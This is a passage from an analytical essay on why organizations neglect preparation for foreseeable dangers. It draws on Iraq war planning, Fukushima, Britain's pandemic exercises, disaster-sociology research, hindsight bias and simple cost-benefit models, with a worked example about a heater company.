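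But Wolfowitz may have been sincere. Shinseki had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia, and Wolfowitz argued that Iraq was different because it had no comparable record of ethnic militias fighting one another. The two men disagreed about which past cases to count as similar, much like the disagreement over American house prices. It is also hard to see what Wolfowitz would have gained from an occupation he expected to fail.

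*Hard Lessons* (2009), by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), which Congress created to track the spending, gives evidence of a more mundane problem. In it, Michael Fitzgerald, who ran war planning at the military headquarters responsible for the invasion, says that his headquarters was not in charge of designing the government that would follow. World Politics Review's *The New Rules*, a review of the book, describes the prewar work on reconstruction as fragmented and largely ignored, and says that the Pentagon took charge of it because the White House expected a quick handover. If rebuilding the country is nobody's main job, nobody's career suffers much when the plan for it is thin. The New York Times, which had read a leaked draft, went further, writing in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Draft Report* that Pentagon planners were hostile to the very idea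 of rebuilding a foreign country.

British ministers made similar assumptions. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that Britain had expected to cut its forces quickly and send only a minimal number of civilians. The Institute for Government quotes the inquiry's conclusion that Britain's preparations were "wholly inadequate", even though the government already had clear indications of how large the task might be. Tony Blair, then prime minister, told the inquiry that the lack of attention to postwar planning was easier to see with hindsight. Chilcot disagreed. The Independent's *Tony Blair made fully aware of post-Saddam chaos risk in Iraq* quotes him as saying that the risks of internal strife, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity "were each explicitly identified" before the invasion.

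The inquiry also found that Blair had not insisted on testing Britain's aims against anything but the best case. According to the passage Prendergast quotes, that case was a well-run, US-led, UN-authorized operation in a fairly safe country. Britain controlled none of those conditions. According to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*, officials seldom challenged untested assumptions, and others did not always follow up when somebody did.

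Better plans might not have prevented the insurgency in Iraq. In *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, Byman (2008) examines whether it was avoidable and concludes that deploying too few troops, lacking a comprehensive plan, and later mistakes such as disbanding the Iraqi army greatly worsened problems that any occupier would have faced. The warnings about Iraq were right about the danger, but it is unclear how much of it preparation could have removed.

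### No credit for a disaster that doesn't happen

Nobody has to punish preparation for people to neglect it. It may be enough that nobody rewards it.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. This estimate applies to spending at the levels of those years. If the government spent much more, each further dollar would presumably prevent less damage, because the best projects would already be funded.

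Timing probably explains some of this. Suppose a town has a 5 percent chance of a serious flood each year, and its mayor serves for four years. The chance of at least one flood during that term is about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴), so a mayor who pays for flood defences will probably leave office before they are needed. Even if a flood comes and the defences hold, residents cannot tell how deep the water would have been without them. People who receive a relief payment, by contrast, know what they received and when.

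Later studies give reason to doubt that voters are so indifferent. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor concluded in 2022 that voters care more about preparedness than legislators think, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which found that people who oppose such spending tend to lack information about it, and that having lived through a disaster matters less. These findings are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, who studied how people had actually voted, because voters may favor preparedness without knowing which politicians funded it. The newer findings also suggest an inexpensive remedy, since a politician who wrongly believes that preparedness earns no votes might change course after seeing a survey.

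The same thing happens inside companies. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why so many firms gain little from well-known methods for improving quality and preventing breakdowns. They attribute this to the delay between neglecting maintenance and seeing the damage. Suppose a factory crew spends 35 hours a week running its machines and 5 hours maintaining them. A manager who needs more output moves the 5 hours into production, and output rises by a seventh that week. The machines deteriorate over months, and once they begin to break down, output falls. The obvious response is to demand more production hours, which makes it harder to resume maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the *capability trap*.

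Managers also learn the wrong lesson from the delay. When a manager cuts maintenance, the figures improve, and that manager may have a new job before the breakdowns start, leaving the next one to take the blame. When a manager restores maintenance, output drops first, because the crew loses production hours at once and the machines improve slowly. Someone who judged the two by a single quarter's results would promote the wrong one. And since the cause of the breakdowns is months old, managers tend to blame the workers and put them under more pressure.

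### How ignoring bad news can spread

Incentives can lead people to keep quiet about a danger they know of, or to neglect it, but they may also change what people believe. Bénabou (2013), *Groupthink*, uses a mathematical model of collective denial to explain how. The people in the model care about how they feel while they wait for the future, and they have some choice over how they interpret and remember bad news.

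A simplified version shows how this works. Several managers are running a project, and they all receive news that it is going to fail. Each can face the news and stop putting effort and money into the project, or explain the news away and carry on. They then wait for the outcome. A manager who expects a bonus enjoys the wait, and one who expects a loss dreads it. At the end, everyone gets the real result. Five quantities matter:

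- *G* is the reward that a manager who ignores the news still expects.
- *A* is what a manager really loses by carrying on.
- *B* is what a manager really loses if all the colleagues carry on.
- *k* is the share of colleagues who do carry on, from 0 to 1.
- *s* is how much a hoped-for or dreaded dollar matters during the wait, compared with a real dollar at the end.

A manager who faces the news will lose *kB* through the colleagues' persistence and dreads that loss in the meantime, for a total of −*kB* − *skB*. A manager who ignores the news loses *kB* and also *A*, but spends the wait looking forward to *G*, for a total of −*kB* − *A* + *sG*. The real loss from colleagues, *kB*, is in both totals and cancels out. Ignoring the news is therefore the more attractive choice when

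*s*(*G* + *kB*) > *A*.

The left side is the manager's emotional gain, which is the pleasure of expecting the reward plus the relief of not dreading what the others are doing. The right side is what the manager actually loses by carrying on. Because *k* is on the left, each colleague who ignores the news makes ignoring it more attractive, as long as *B* is positive. If colleagues are steering the company into a loss, a manager who is realistic cannot stop the loss and has to live with knowing about it.

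In this example, amounts are in thousands of dollars, with *G* = 20, *A* = 15, *B* = 40 and *s* = 0.5. The table shows one manager's total in each case.

| | No colleague ignores the news | Every colleague ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 0 | −60 |
| Ignore the news | −5 | −45 |

The manager does better to be realistic if all the colleagues are, but if all of them are in denial, denial is better by 15. The two choices are equal when a quarter of the colleagues ignore the news, since 0.5 × (20 + 40 × 0.25) is exactly 15, and above that share denial is better. Two companies with the same staff and the same news can therefore settle into opposite habits. Where everyone ignores the news, each manager ends up at −45, even after counting the pleasure of hoping. Each could have had 0 if all had been realistic, but no manager gains by being the only one to change.

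The effect reverses if colleagues' extra work rescues part of the project, so that *B* is negative. The more of them carry on, the less there is to dread, and the easier it becomes to face the truth. Bénabou finds that denial is self-limiting when it benefits other people and contagious when it harms them. He calls the contagious case "Mutually Assured Delusion". Competition between AI developers might be an example, if one company's haste makes the future more dangerous for the rest.

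The simplified version assumes that a manager who ignores bad news fully believes their own optimism. People who know they tend to explain bad news away would trust their optimism less and so gain less from denial, but harmful denial by colleagues would still push them toward it.

In a hierarchy, the loss *B* is usually large for a subordinate whose boss carries on with a failing project, and small for a boss whose subordinate does the same. Beliefs should therefore spread mostly from leaders to staff. The model also helps to explain why organizations treat dissent inconsistently. Before any bad news arrives, everyone would benefit from a rule that protects people who speak up. Once it has arrived and most people are ignoring it, someone who keeps bringing it up takes away the only benefit they get from ignoring it.

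Bénabou's model shows that sensible people could end up in collective denial, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Employees who were only afraid of the boss would stay just as silent in meetings. How people invest their own money might distinguish denial from fear. By that test, the Bear Stearns executives who had invested in their own funds, which later failed, look more like people in denial.

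### Preparing in secret

If people are punished for preparing openly, they can prepare quietly. An outsider who sees no plan may then be wrong to conclude that none exists.

In May 2015, a year before the referendum, a few senior economists at the Bank of England were starting to study how leaving the EU would affect the economy. Channel 4 News' *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015) reported that the Bank meant to keep the study, called Project Bookend, from the press and from most of its own staff. In an email quoted by WCLK (2015), an official proposed that nobody write to the relevant team about it, and that the team's head mention only a short-term project. The public learned of the study because the Bank's head of press mistakenly forwarded this email to an editor at the Guardian.

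The leak exposed the Bank to some of what Hammond later said he feared. The Labour Party criticized its "secrecy and concealment". The Bank replied that studying a stated government policy was "one of the bank's responsibilities", as DW's *Bank of England confirms Brexit research* reported, and it continued the work. It stayed discreet where it could. In April 2016 its directors discussed the referendum and left part of the discussion out of the minutes they published in June, according to the Bank's *Addendum to April Published Minutes* (2016). They released that part in July. By then people were criticizing the Bank for having said too much in public before the vote. Its directors concluded that saying less would not have been realistic, according to the Bank's *Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2016).

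Secrecy suits some preparations much better than others. A few economists can write a study without telling anyone, but the Bank had to announce its loan auctions so that banks could bid. Secret plans are also harder to test, since the people who would have to carry them out can't point out flaws. A later official review of Britain's preparations for leaving the EU, quoted in the Gibraltar Chronicle, found that an "instinct for secrecy in government" can hinder coordination and any sense of urgency. By October 2019 these preparations occupied 22,000 civil servants.

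In the spring of 2016, ministers could probably have had a few trusted officials draft options papers without much risk of a leak, but they could not have recruited a team of trade negotiators unnoticed.

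## The view that paper plans replace working ones

A published plan can leave an organization less prepared than it looks. Suppose the heater company's bank asks what will happen if the thermostats are late, and the company sends back a twelve-page continuity plan. The plan names a second factory that nobody has visited and a response team that has never met. It reassures the bank, and it also reassures the head of operations, who now thinks somebody has dealt with the problem. When the purchasing staff bring up the late orders again, they hear that there is already a plan for that.

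On this view, a company can fail to prepare because its people follow procedures that produce only a document when it needs, for example, a factory. That is possible even if nobody misjudges the odds or fears for their career. Much of the research on how this happens comes from sociologists who studied disasters, especially Barry Turner, Diane Vaughan and Lee Clarke.

### How a known gap can last for years

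In the 1970s Turner read 84 British inquiry reports on accidents. He argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an *incubation period*, often years long, when evidence against the official view of a danger builds up but doesn't change that view. One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The National Coal Board had detailed safety rules for work underground but no policy on the heaps outside. Some heaps had slid before, and local officials had written to the Board about the danger to the school.

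Turner starts from the fact that no organization can watch everything. Staff learn from its rules and training which dangers to look for, and the Board's staff looked for the ones that had always killed miners. Warnings about other dangers had no obvious recipient and tended to come from outsiders, who the staff believed knew less about coal than they did. Because the Board worked hard on underground safety, its managers could sincerely believe that they took safety seriously.

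Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings. When engineers found a scorched one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they ran tests, concluded that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and approved the next flight. Later rings came back in worse condition. Each time, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*.

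She found that people did this by following the rules. NASA required a written justification for each anomaly, and the justifications engineers wrote became part of the evidence that the joint was an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised waiting because unusually cold weather was forecast. They had few measurements to support their worry, and NASA managers held them to the usual standard of proof. The engineers therefore had to show that the shuttle was unsafe to fly, although the procedure was meant to establish that it was safe.

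Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about the plans themselves. An oil company wants to ship crude through Alaskan waters, and regulators want to know that it could handle a huge spill. Nobody has ever cleaned up one that large, so the planners treat it as a small spill that needs more boats. (American civil defense planners similarly treated the evacuation of cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of successful peacetime evacuations.) The comparison makes the plan look like ordinary technical work, which regulators can approve. Clarke calls the result a *fantasy document*, an official plan that reassures its audience but could not work in the event it describes.

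The oil companies at the Alaskan port of Valdez had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, a size they expected about once in 241 years. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled somewhat more than that. The plan called for a barge with containment equipment to reach the ship within about five hours, but the barge was out of service for repairs and took about fourteen.

Clarke does not think that the people who write such plans are usually lying, or that all plans are fantasies. Crews deal with small spills often, and each one shows them what to correct. So a useful question about any plan, including an AI developer's safety framework, is whether anybody has ever done what it describes.

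All three sociologists mostly studied organizations after they had failed. The files of organizations that didn't fail might contain just as many warning signs, such as scorched rings and unanswered letters. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a gap can last than of how often one ends in disaster.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's northeastern coast from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as the designers had intended. But a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and most ways of cooling it need electricity. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the buildings that held most of the generators, switchgear and batteries, and three reactors melted down.

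The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of how high a tsunami could be.

| | Meters above sea level |
|---|---|
| Design tsunami in the 1960s | 3.1 |
| TEPCO's revision of 2002 | 5.7 |
| TEPCO's revision of 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground under reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| TEPCO's internal estimate of 2008 | up to 15.7 |
| Water level on 11 March 2011 | about 14 to 15 |

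The revisions of 2002 and 2009 used a method based on the earthquakes recorded near each stretch of coast, and nobody had recorded a great earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima. In 2002 a government panel of seismologists concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along that trench. TEPCO's engineers applied this conclusion in 2008 by simulating an earthquake off Fukushima like one that had struck further north in 1896, and got a wave of 15.7 meters. A sea wall against such a wave would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. That July, executives decided to keep the existing design height while they had the country's civil engineering society study the method. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

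The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a fact-finding mission that spring, which noted that TEPCO had raised its expected tsunami height to 5.7 meters without changing the plant's licensing documents (IAEA, 2011). According to a passage from the agency's full 2015 report, quoted by the International Business Times, TEPCO took no "interim compensatory measures" after its estimates rose, and the regulator did not require any.

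The rules also gave TEPCO little reason to prepare for the effects of a flood. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told power companies in its 1990 design guide that they need not consider a long loss of all alternating current, because they could expect to repair the power lines or generators in time. At Fukushima the loss lasted more than a week. A working group had reconsidered the exemption in the early 1990s and kept it. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes how the safety commission then asked the power companies to write the rationale.

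The parliamentary investigators also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power. TEPCO's plan for losing power at one reactor was to connect it to the reactor next door. That would work if a generator broke, but a flood could knock out power at both reactors. The government's emergency headquarters, five kilometers away, had no filters against radioactive dust, and officials abandoned it within days.

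Much of what would have helped was cheap compared with a sea wall. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors to the rooms with the switchgear and batteries, or put spare switchgear on higher ground. Two generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. TEPCO could also have stored portable pumps and generators uphill and trained operators to work without power. Instead, workers took batteries out of cars to run the gauges. American plants had kept similar portable equipment since the September 2001 attacks, on their regulator's orders. Japanese regulators knew of those orders but did not tell TEPCO about them, and the parliamentary investigators thought that telling TEPCO might have prevented the accident.

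The investigators called the accident "manmade". In a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, they traced it to "organizational and regulatory systems that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions" rather than to the competence of any individual.

Japanese courts have been more forgiving. In a criminal case that ended in 2025, they acquitted TEPCO's former executives of negligence because they did not consider the seismologists' 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige the executives to stop the plant. In a separate 2022 case, the Supreme Court found that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the flood, since the real earthquake was much larger and the water came from a different direction. These are good arguments against blaming TEPCO for not closing the plant or building the wall. They are much weaker as a defense of its failure to install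 watertight doors, which would have helped against a flood from any direction, and one of the Supreme Court judges dissented partly on that ground.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The former judge Heather Hallett, who led the British government's public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

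The only nationwide plan for a pandemic was a 2011 strategy for influenza. It assumed that, without effective treatment, half the population would fall ill and 2.5 percent of those would die, which comes to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It considered a new virus almost certainly impossible to contain, so the aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks. Hallett points out that being well prepared therefore meant being able to manage that many deaths, not prevent them.

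This was a defensible view of influenza, which has infected most of the world's population in every pandemic since 1918. Coronaviruses had behaved differently. In 2003 health workers used contact tracing and quarantine to stop SARS, a severe disease caused by a coronavirus, after about 8,000 cases worldwide. They had no vaccine, effective treatment or rapid test.

Britain's official risk assessment covered both kinds of outbreak, with one worst-case scenario for each. The 2019 edition had these figures.

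| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| People harmed but not killed | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Planners' assumption about its spread | No allowance for countermeasures | Basic contact tracing would control it |

The planners had in effect assumed that an outbreak would either be large and unstoppable or small and containable. Covid-19 was large, with more than 225,000 deaths in Britain by June 2023, but governments could still slow it, as South Korea and Taiwan did early on with testing, tracing and quarantine. Hallett found no adequate explanation for the gap between the two scenarios. The expert committee whose advice informed the smaller scenario had warned that it could not estimate how bad such an outbreak might get.

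Editions of the risk assessment from 2008 to 2019 also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked the government for it and received only one health agency's 2003 interim plan and another agency's internal plan for a related disease. Hallett was not satisfied that the national plan had ever existed.

People inside the government had questioned the assumption about spread. Sir Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials were not consistently using the risk assessment to decide how to prevent emergencies. He raised this twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record".

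### Two exercises and what followed

In 2016 officials rehearsed both kinds of outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had killed about a third of known patients. The simulated outbreak began with three people in hospital and grew to 50 cases with 650 contacts. The participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak the year before, and discussed whether Britain could use hotels for quarantine. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

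The Department of Health did not assign these actions to anyone. Its top official told the inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them, but it never finished the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. By September 2016 the department had also paused a separate study of quarantine methods in East Asia while prioritizing its workload, and the study was still on hold when Covid-19 arrived. The association representing local councils did not learn of Alice until the autumn of 2022.

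Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". But an exercise can expose a gap only if it includes the situation in which the gap would matter, and Cygnus began too late in the imaginary pandemic for anyone to try stopping it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) confirms that the organizers did not design it to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

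In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, asked officials to consider "more radical measures to control transmission", but the work plan they drew up in April left this out. The committee never met again. The board carrying out the work did not meet for a year from November 2018. The government had neglected to plan for leaving the EU, and at the time it was moving staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving without a deal.

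Official accounts from June 2020 differ on what had happened to Cygnus's 22 recommendations. According to Hansard's *Tuesday 9th June 2020* (2020), the health minister Lord Bethell assured the House of Lords that the government had completed them by the spring of 2018. The government's internal tally from June 2020 listed eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. In November the department said publicly that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward", which could fit either account.

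The tally, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that paperwork can both understate and overstate readiness. Officials marked the lesson on antiviral drugs as unfinished, although Britain had a stockpile, because they continually review the plans for using it. They marked the lesson on a surge of hospital patients as complete, although the finished work was only two unpublished briefing papers. The health service was still developing the practical guidance for hospitals, which it would publish when a pandemic came.

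When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned the 2011 strategy almost at once. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate". He had been in charge of it for eighteen months, and said he had been reassured to hear that a board was working on the lessons of Cygnus. The inquiry's later report on decisions during the pandemic, summarized in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), concludes that the response was often "too little, too late". In it, Hallett accepts that the lockdowns saved lives, but says the governments' own acts and omissions made them inevitable.

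### A danger that was nobody's job

Organizations in both countries had the excluded scenario on file: TEPCO had the 15.7-meter estimate, and the Department of Health had the report on Exercise Alice. But in each country, a rule or doctrine meant that nobody was responsible for acting on it. Japan's safety commission had exempted power companies from considering a long blackout, so a TEPCO manager who ignored that risk was complying with the guidance, and inspectors had no requirement to enforce.

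In Britain, the team that worked on dangerous new diseases expected small numbers of patients, and had eight beds in specialist centers for airborne diseases. The pandemic team expected millions of patients and did not try to stop the spread. Neither team was responsible for mass testing, and the head of Public Health England, which developed tests, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or contact tracing. The Treasury planned only for economic emergencies, so it had no plan for paying people to stay at home.

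Both cases suggest that people did not fail to prepare simply because they misjudged the odds. When TEPCO received a much higher estimate, it commissioned a study instead of preparing. British officials already rated pandemic influenza as the country's gravest civil risk, with about a 3 percent chance each year. Misjudgment did play a part in Britain, where officials treated SARS as typical of what a new coronavirus could do.

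This explanation is harder to separate from the one about incentives, at least in Japan. A company that admitted its plant could flood risked lawsuits, expensive building work and perhaps a shutdown, and the parliamentary investigators thought such worries had influenced TEPCO and its regulators. The unwritten paper on South Korea is a clearer case. Writing it would have taken an official a few weeks, it threatened no minister's policy in any obvious way, and voters would never have heard of it. The better explanation for its absence is that writing it was nobody's job.

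Shortages of money and staff mattered too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. But shortages don't explain which work an organization drops. When the department had to choose, it paused the quarantine study, which no strategy required.

### What the plans did provide

Defenders of planning can reply that parts of these same plans worked. One of the four main lessons of Cygnus was that temporary changes to the law would help in a severe pandemic, and officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill with clauses for all four nations of the United Kingdom. In early 2020 they used this draft as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act. A submission to ministers, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave 31 March as the target date for the bill to become law,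 ahead of the expected peak. Parliament passed it on 25 March, six days after the government introduced it. Writing such a law from scratch for four nations during an emergency would almost certainly have taken longer.

Officials had also signed "sleeping contracts" with researchers, who agreed in advance to start work when a pandemic began, and one paid for telephone surveys on how the public was responding to government advice. Even Operation Yellowhammer helped in some ways, leaving the government with larger stocks of critical medicines, a better understanding of supply chains and about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could move to the pandemic response. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit". Hallett accepts these benefits but thinks a system that must stop preparing for one emergency in order to prepare for another is under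 too much strain.

At Fukushima, an emergency generator at reactor 6 kept running because it stood above the water and was cooled by air, not by the flooded seawater pumps. Operators shared its power with reactor 5, and neither reactor melted down. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO had also built an earthquake-resistant emergency center on higher ground at Fukushima. The center opened in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami, and staff directed the response from it.

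The draft bill was only a written plan, but it was useful because Parliament would need a text and officials had already settled the wording with the other governments involved. A document alone would do less for hospital surges, since hospitals would also need beds and nurses. Britain's new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, builds on this use of prepared legislation. According to National Health Executive, it replaces the 2011 plan and promises an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", with legislative options for different pathogens. The Department of Health and Social Care now organizes its planning around how diseases spread, which should make it less likely that no team takes responsibility for a new virus.

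But no government could have prepared for everything. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, advised that it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. Hallett agreed, adding that false alarms also do harm and that a government has to avoid both complacency and overreaction.

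## The view that most unpreparedness is reasonable

An organization that prepared for everything its staff could imagine going wrong would have little money left for its actual work. It therefore has to leave most dangers unaddressed, and occasionally one of them happens. An inquiry then finds a memo that mentioned it. A skeptic would reply that there are thousands of such memos, nearly all about things that never happened, and that most unpreparedness is a sensible risk that turned out badly.

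### Why ignored warnings look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes experiments that Fischhoff first reported in 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a British campaign against Gurkha fighters in Nepal, which began in 1814. One group then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the passage with an added sentence saying how the campaign had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four were false.

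| Outcome | Estimate from students who read no ending | Estimate from students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they read also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated it the most important fact in the passage, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it much less important. Investigators who know that a disaster happened may judge old memos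 in the same way.

In a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. In a third, people also overestimated how much others had known at the time, which is roughly what an inquiry has to judge.

Hundreds of papers have since discussed the bias, but attempts to repeat the original study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect in 2021, and two more recent ones found no effect. The bias is probably real, but its size is less certain.

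Some revision after a surprise is also legitimate. Suppose the heater company thought it equally likely that floods reach the thermostat factory one year in fifty or one year in five, which averages to an 11 percent chance each year. If a flood then comes, the company should be about 91 percent confident in the higher rate, because that rate makes a flood ten times as likely. Its estimate for next year should rise to about 18 percent, but this doesn't mean it should have used 18 percent before the flood.

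Hindsight bias can also leave people less prepared. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) points out that if past events all seem predictable, people may expect too few surprises.

### Signals and false alarms

In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff writes that *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the RAND historian of military intelligence Roberta Wohlstetter, strongly influenced his research. The book explains that before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American officials had many signs that it was about to attack somewhere, but a lot of them pointed to Southeast Asia or Siberia. Different agencies held different pieces of the evidence, and secrecy rules kept them from sharing some of it. Wohlstetter called the misleading or irrelevant information *noise*. American codebreakers had intercepted an order to the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay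 in the harbor. The order seems decisive now, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, though in less detail.

Even a good warning signal can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose an army suffers one surprise attack in ten years. A certain pattern of enemy radio traffic appears just before 90 percent of attacks, but also in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. Ten years contain about 520 weeks, so the army can expect about 26 false alarms. Only about one alarm in thirty will be real, so an officer who ignores the next one will almost certainly be right.

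If an organization responds to every alarm, people stop listening. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) gives an example from Israel. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they would in October, but none came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that after this mistake he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. He was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the enemy sees that the defenders are ready and calls off the attack.

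Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right about 96 percent of the time, and his two mistakes were presumably the world wars.

The same problem came up after the attacks of September 2001. An expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorism Risks and ’Timeless Problems’* warned that following up every worrying scrap of information would take far more staff and waste much of their effort, and that people would then tire of precautions until the next disaster. An analyst with weak evidence must therefore choose between warning now, perhaps wrongly, and waiting until it may be too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice mathematically and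 applies it to Pearl Harbor.

Some people are still to blame despite the noise. Betts thinks the worst intelligence failures come mainly from leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, a formerly confidential article from the CIA's archives, discusses how national stereotypes and wishful thinking can distort an intelligence officer's views. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" more than a lack of skill in reading signals.

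The argument from noise also fits some dangers better than others. Japan was hiding its fleet, but the heater company's purchasing staff could see that the thermostat factory was delivering late.

### When preparing is worth the money

The skeptic's case depends on a calculation. Let *p* be the probability of the bad scenario, *L* the loss if it happens to an unprepared organization, *r* the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, when

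*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Suppose the heaters travel by ship, and a dock strike in September would cost the company $2 million in lost sales. For $120,000 it can reserve space on cargo planes, which would save 60 percent of those sales. The shipping clerk puts the chance of a strike at 4 percent. The reservation is worth 0.04 × $2 million × 0.6, or $48,000, much less than it costs, so the company is right not to buy it.

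With everything else unchanged, the reservation is worth exactly its price if the probability is 10 percent. At 15 percent it is worth $180,000, and leaving it out is a mistake. One phone call would tell the clerk that the dockworkers' contract runs out on 31 August, and that might raise the clerk's estimate from 4 to 15 percent.

The other numbers matter as much as the probability. If the planes could carry only a tenth of the heaters, *r* would be 0.1, and the reservation would be worth $30,000 even with a 15 percent chance of a strike. This is one reason to judge each preparation against a danger separately. At Fukushima, for instance, watertight doors may have been worth buying even if a sea wall was not.

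A company can make this calculation correctly every time and still look negligent. Suppose it faces fifty unrelated dangers a year, each with the same figures as the strike at 4 percent. Preparing for all of them would cost $6 million and save $2.4 million on average, so it rightly prepares for none. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 87 percent (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), so in most years the company is hit by a danger it had foreseen and chosen not to prepare for.

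The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky concluded that organizations facing this sort of uncertainty should mostly stop trying to guess which danger is coming. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted *anticipation*, predicting and preventing particular dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with whatever happens and learn from it. Money spent on a danger that never arrives is mostly wasted, but spare cash, knowledge and adaptable staff are useful in many emergencies. If a reserve costing $500,000 a year let the heater company cut any of the fifty losses by a quarter, the company would save $1 million a year on average. The British civil servants who prepared for leaving the EU without a deal and then moved to the pandemic response are a real example of adaptable staff.

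Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is better when people understand a danger well and have a safe remedy for it. Resilience also takes time. A company with plenty of cash still can't get thermostats in August from a factory that needs until November to make and test its first batch.

### Unknown probabilities and unrecoverable losses

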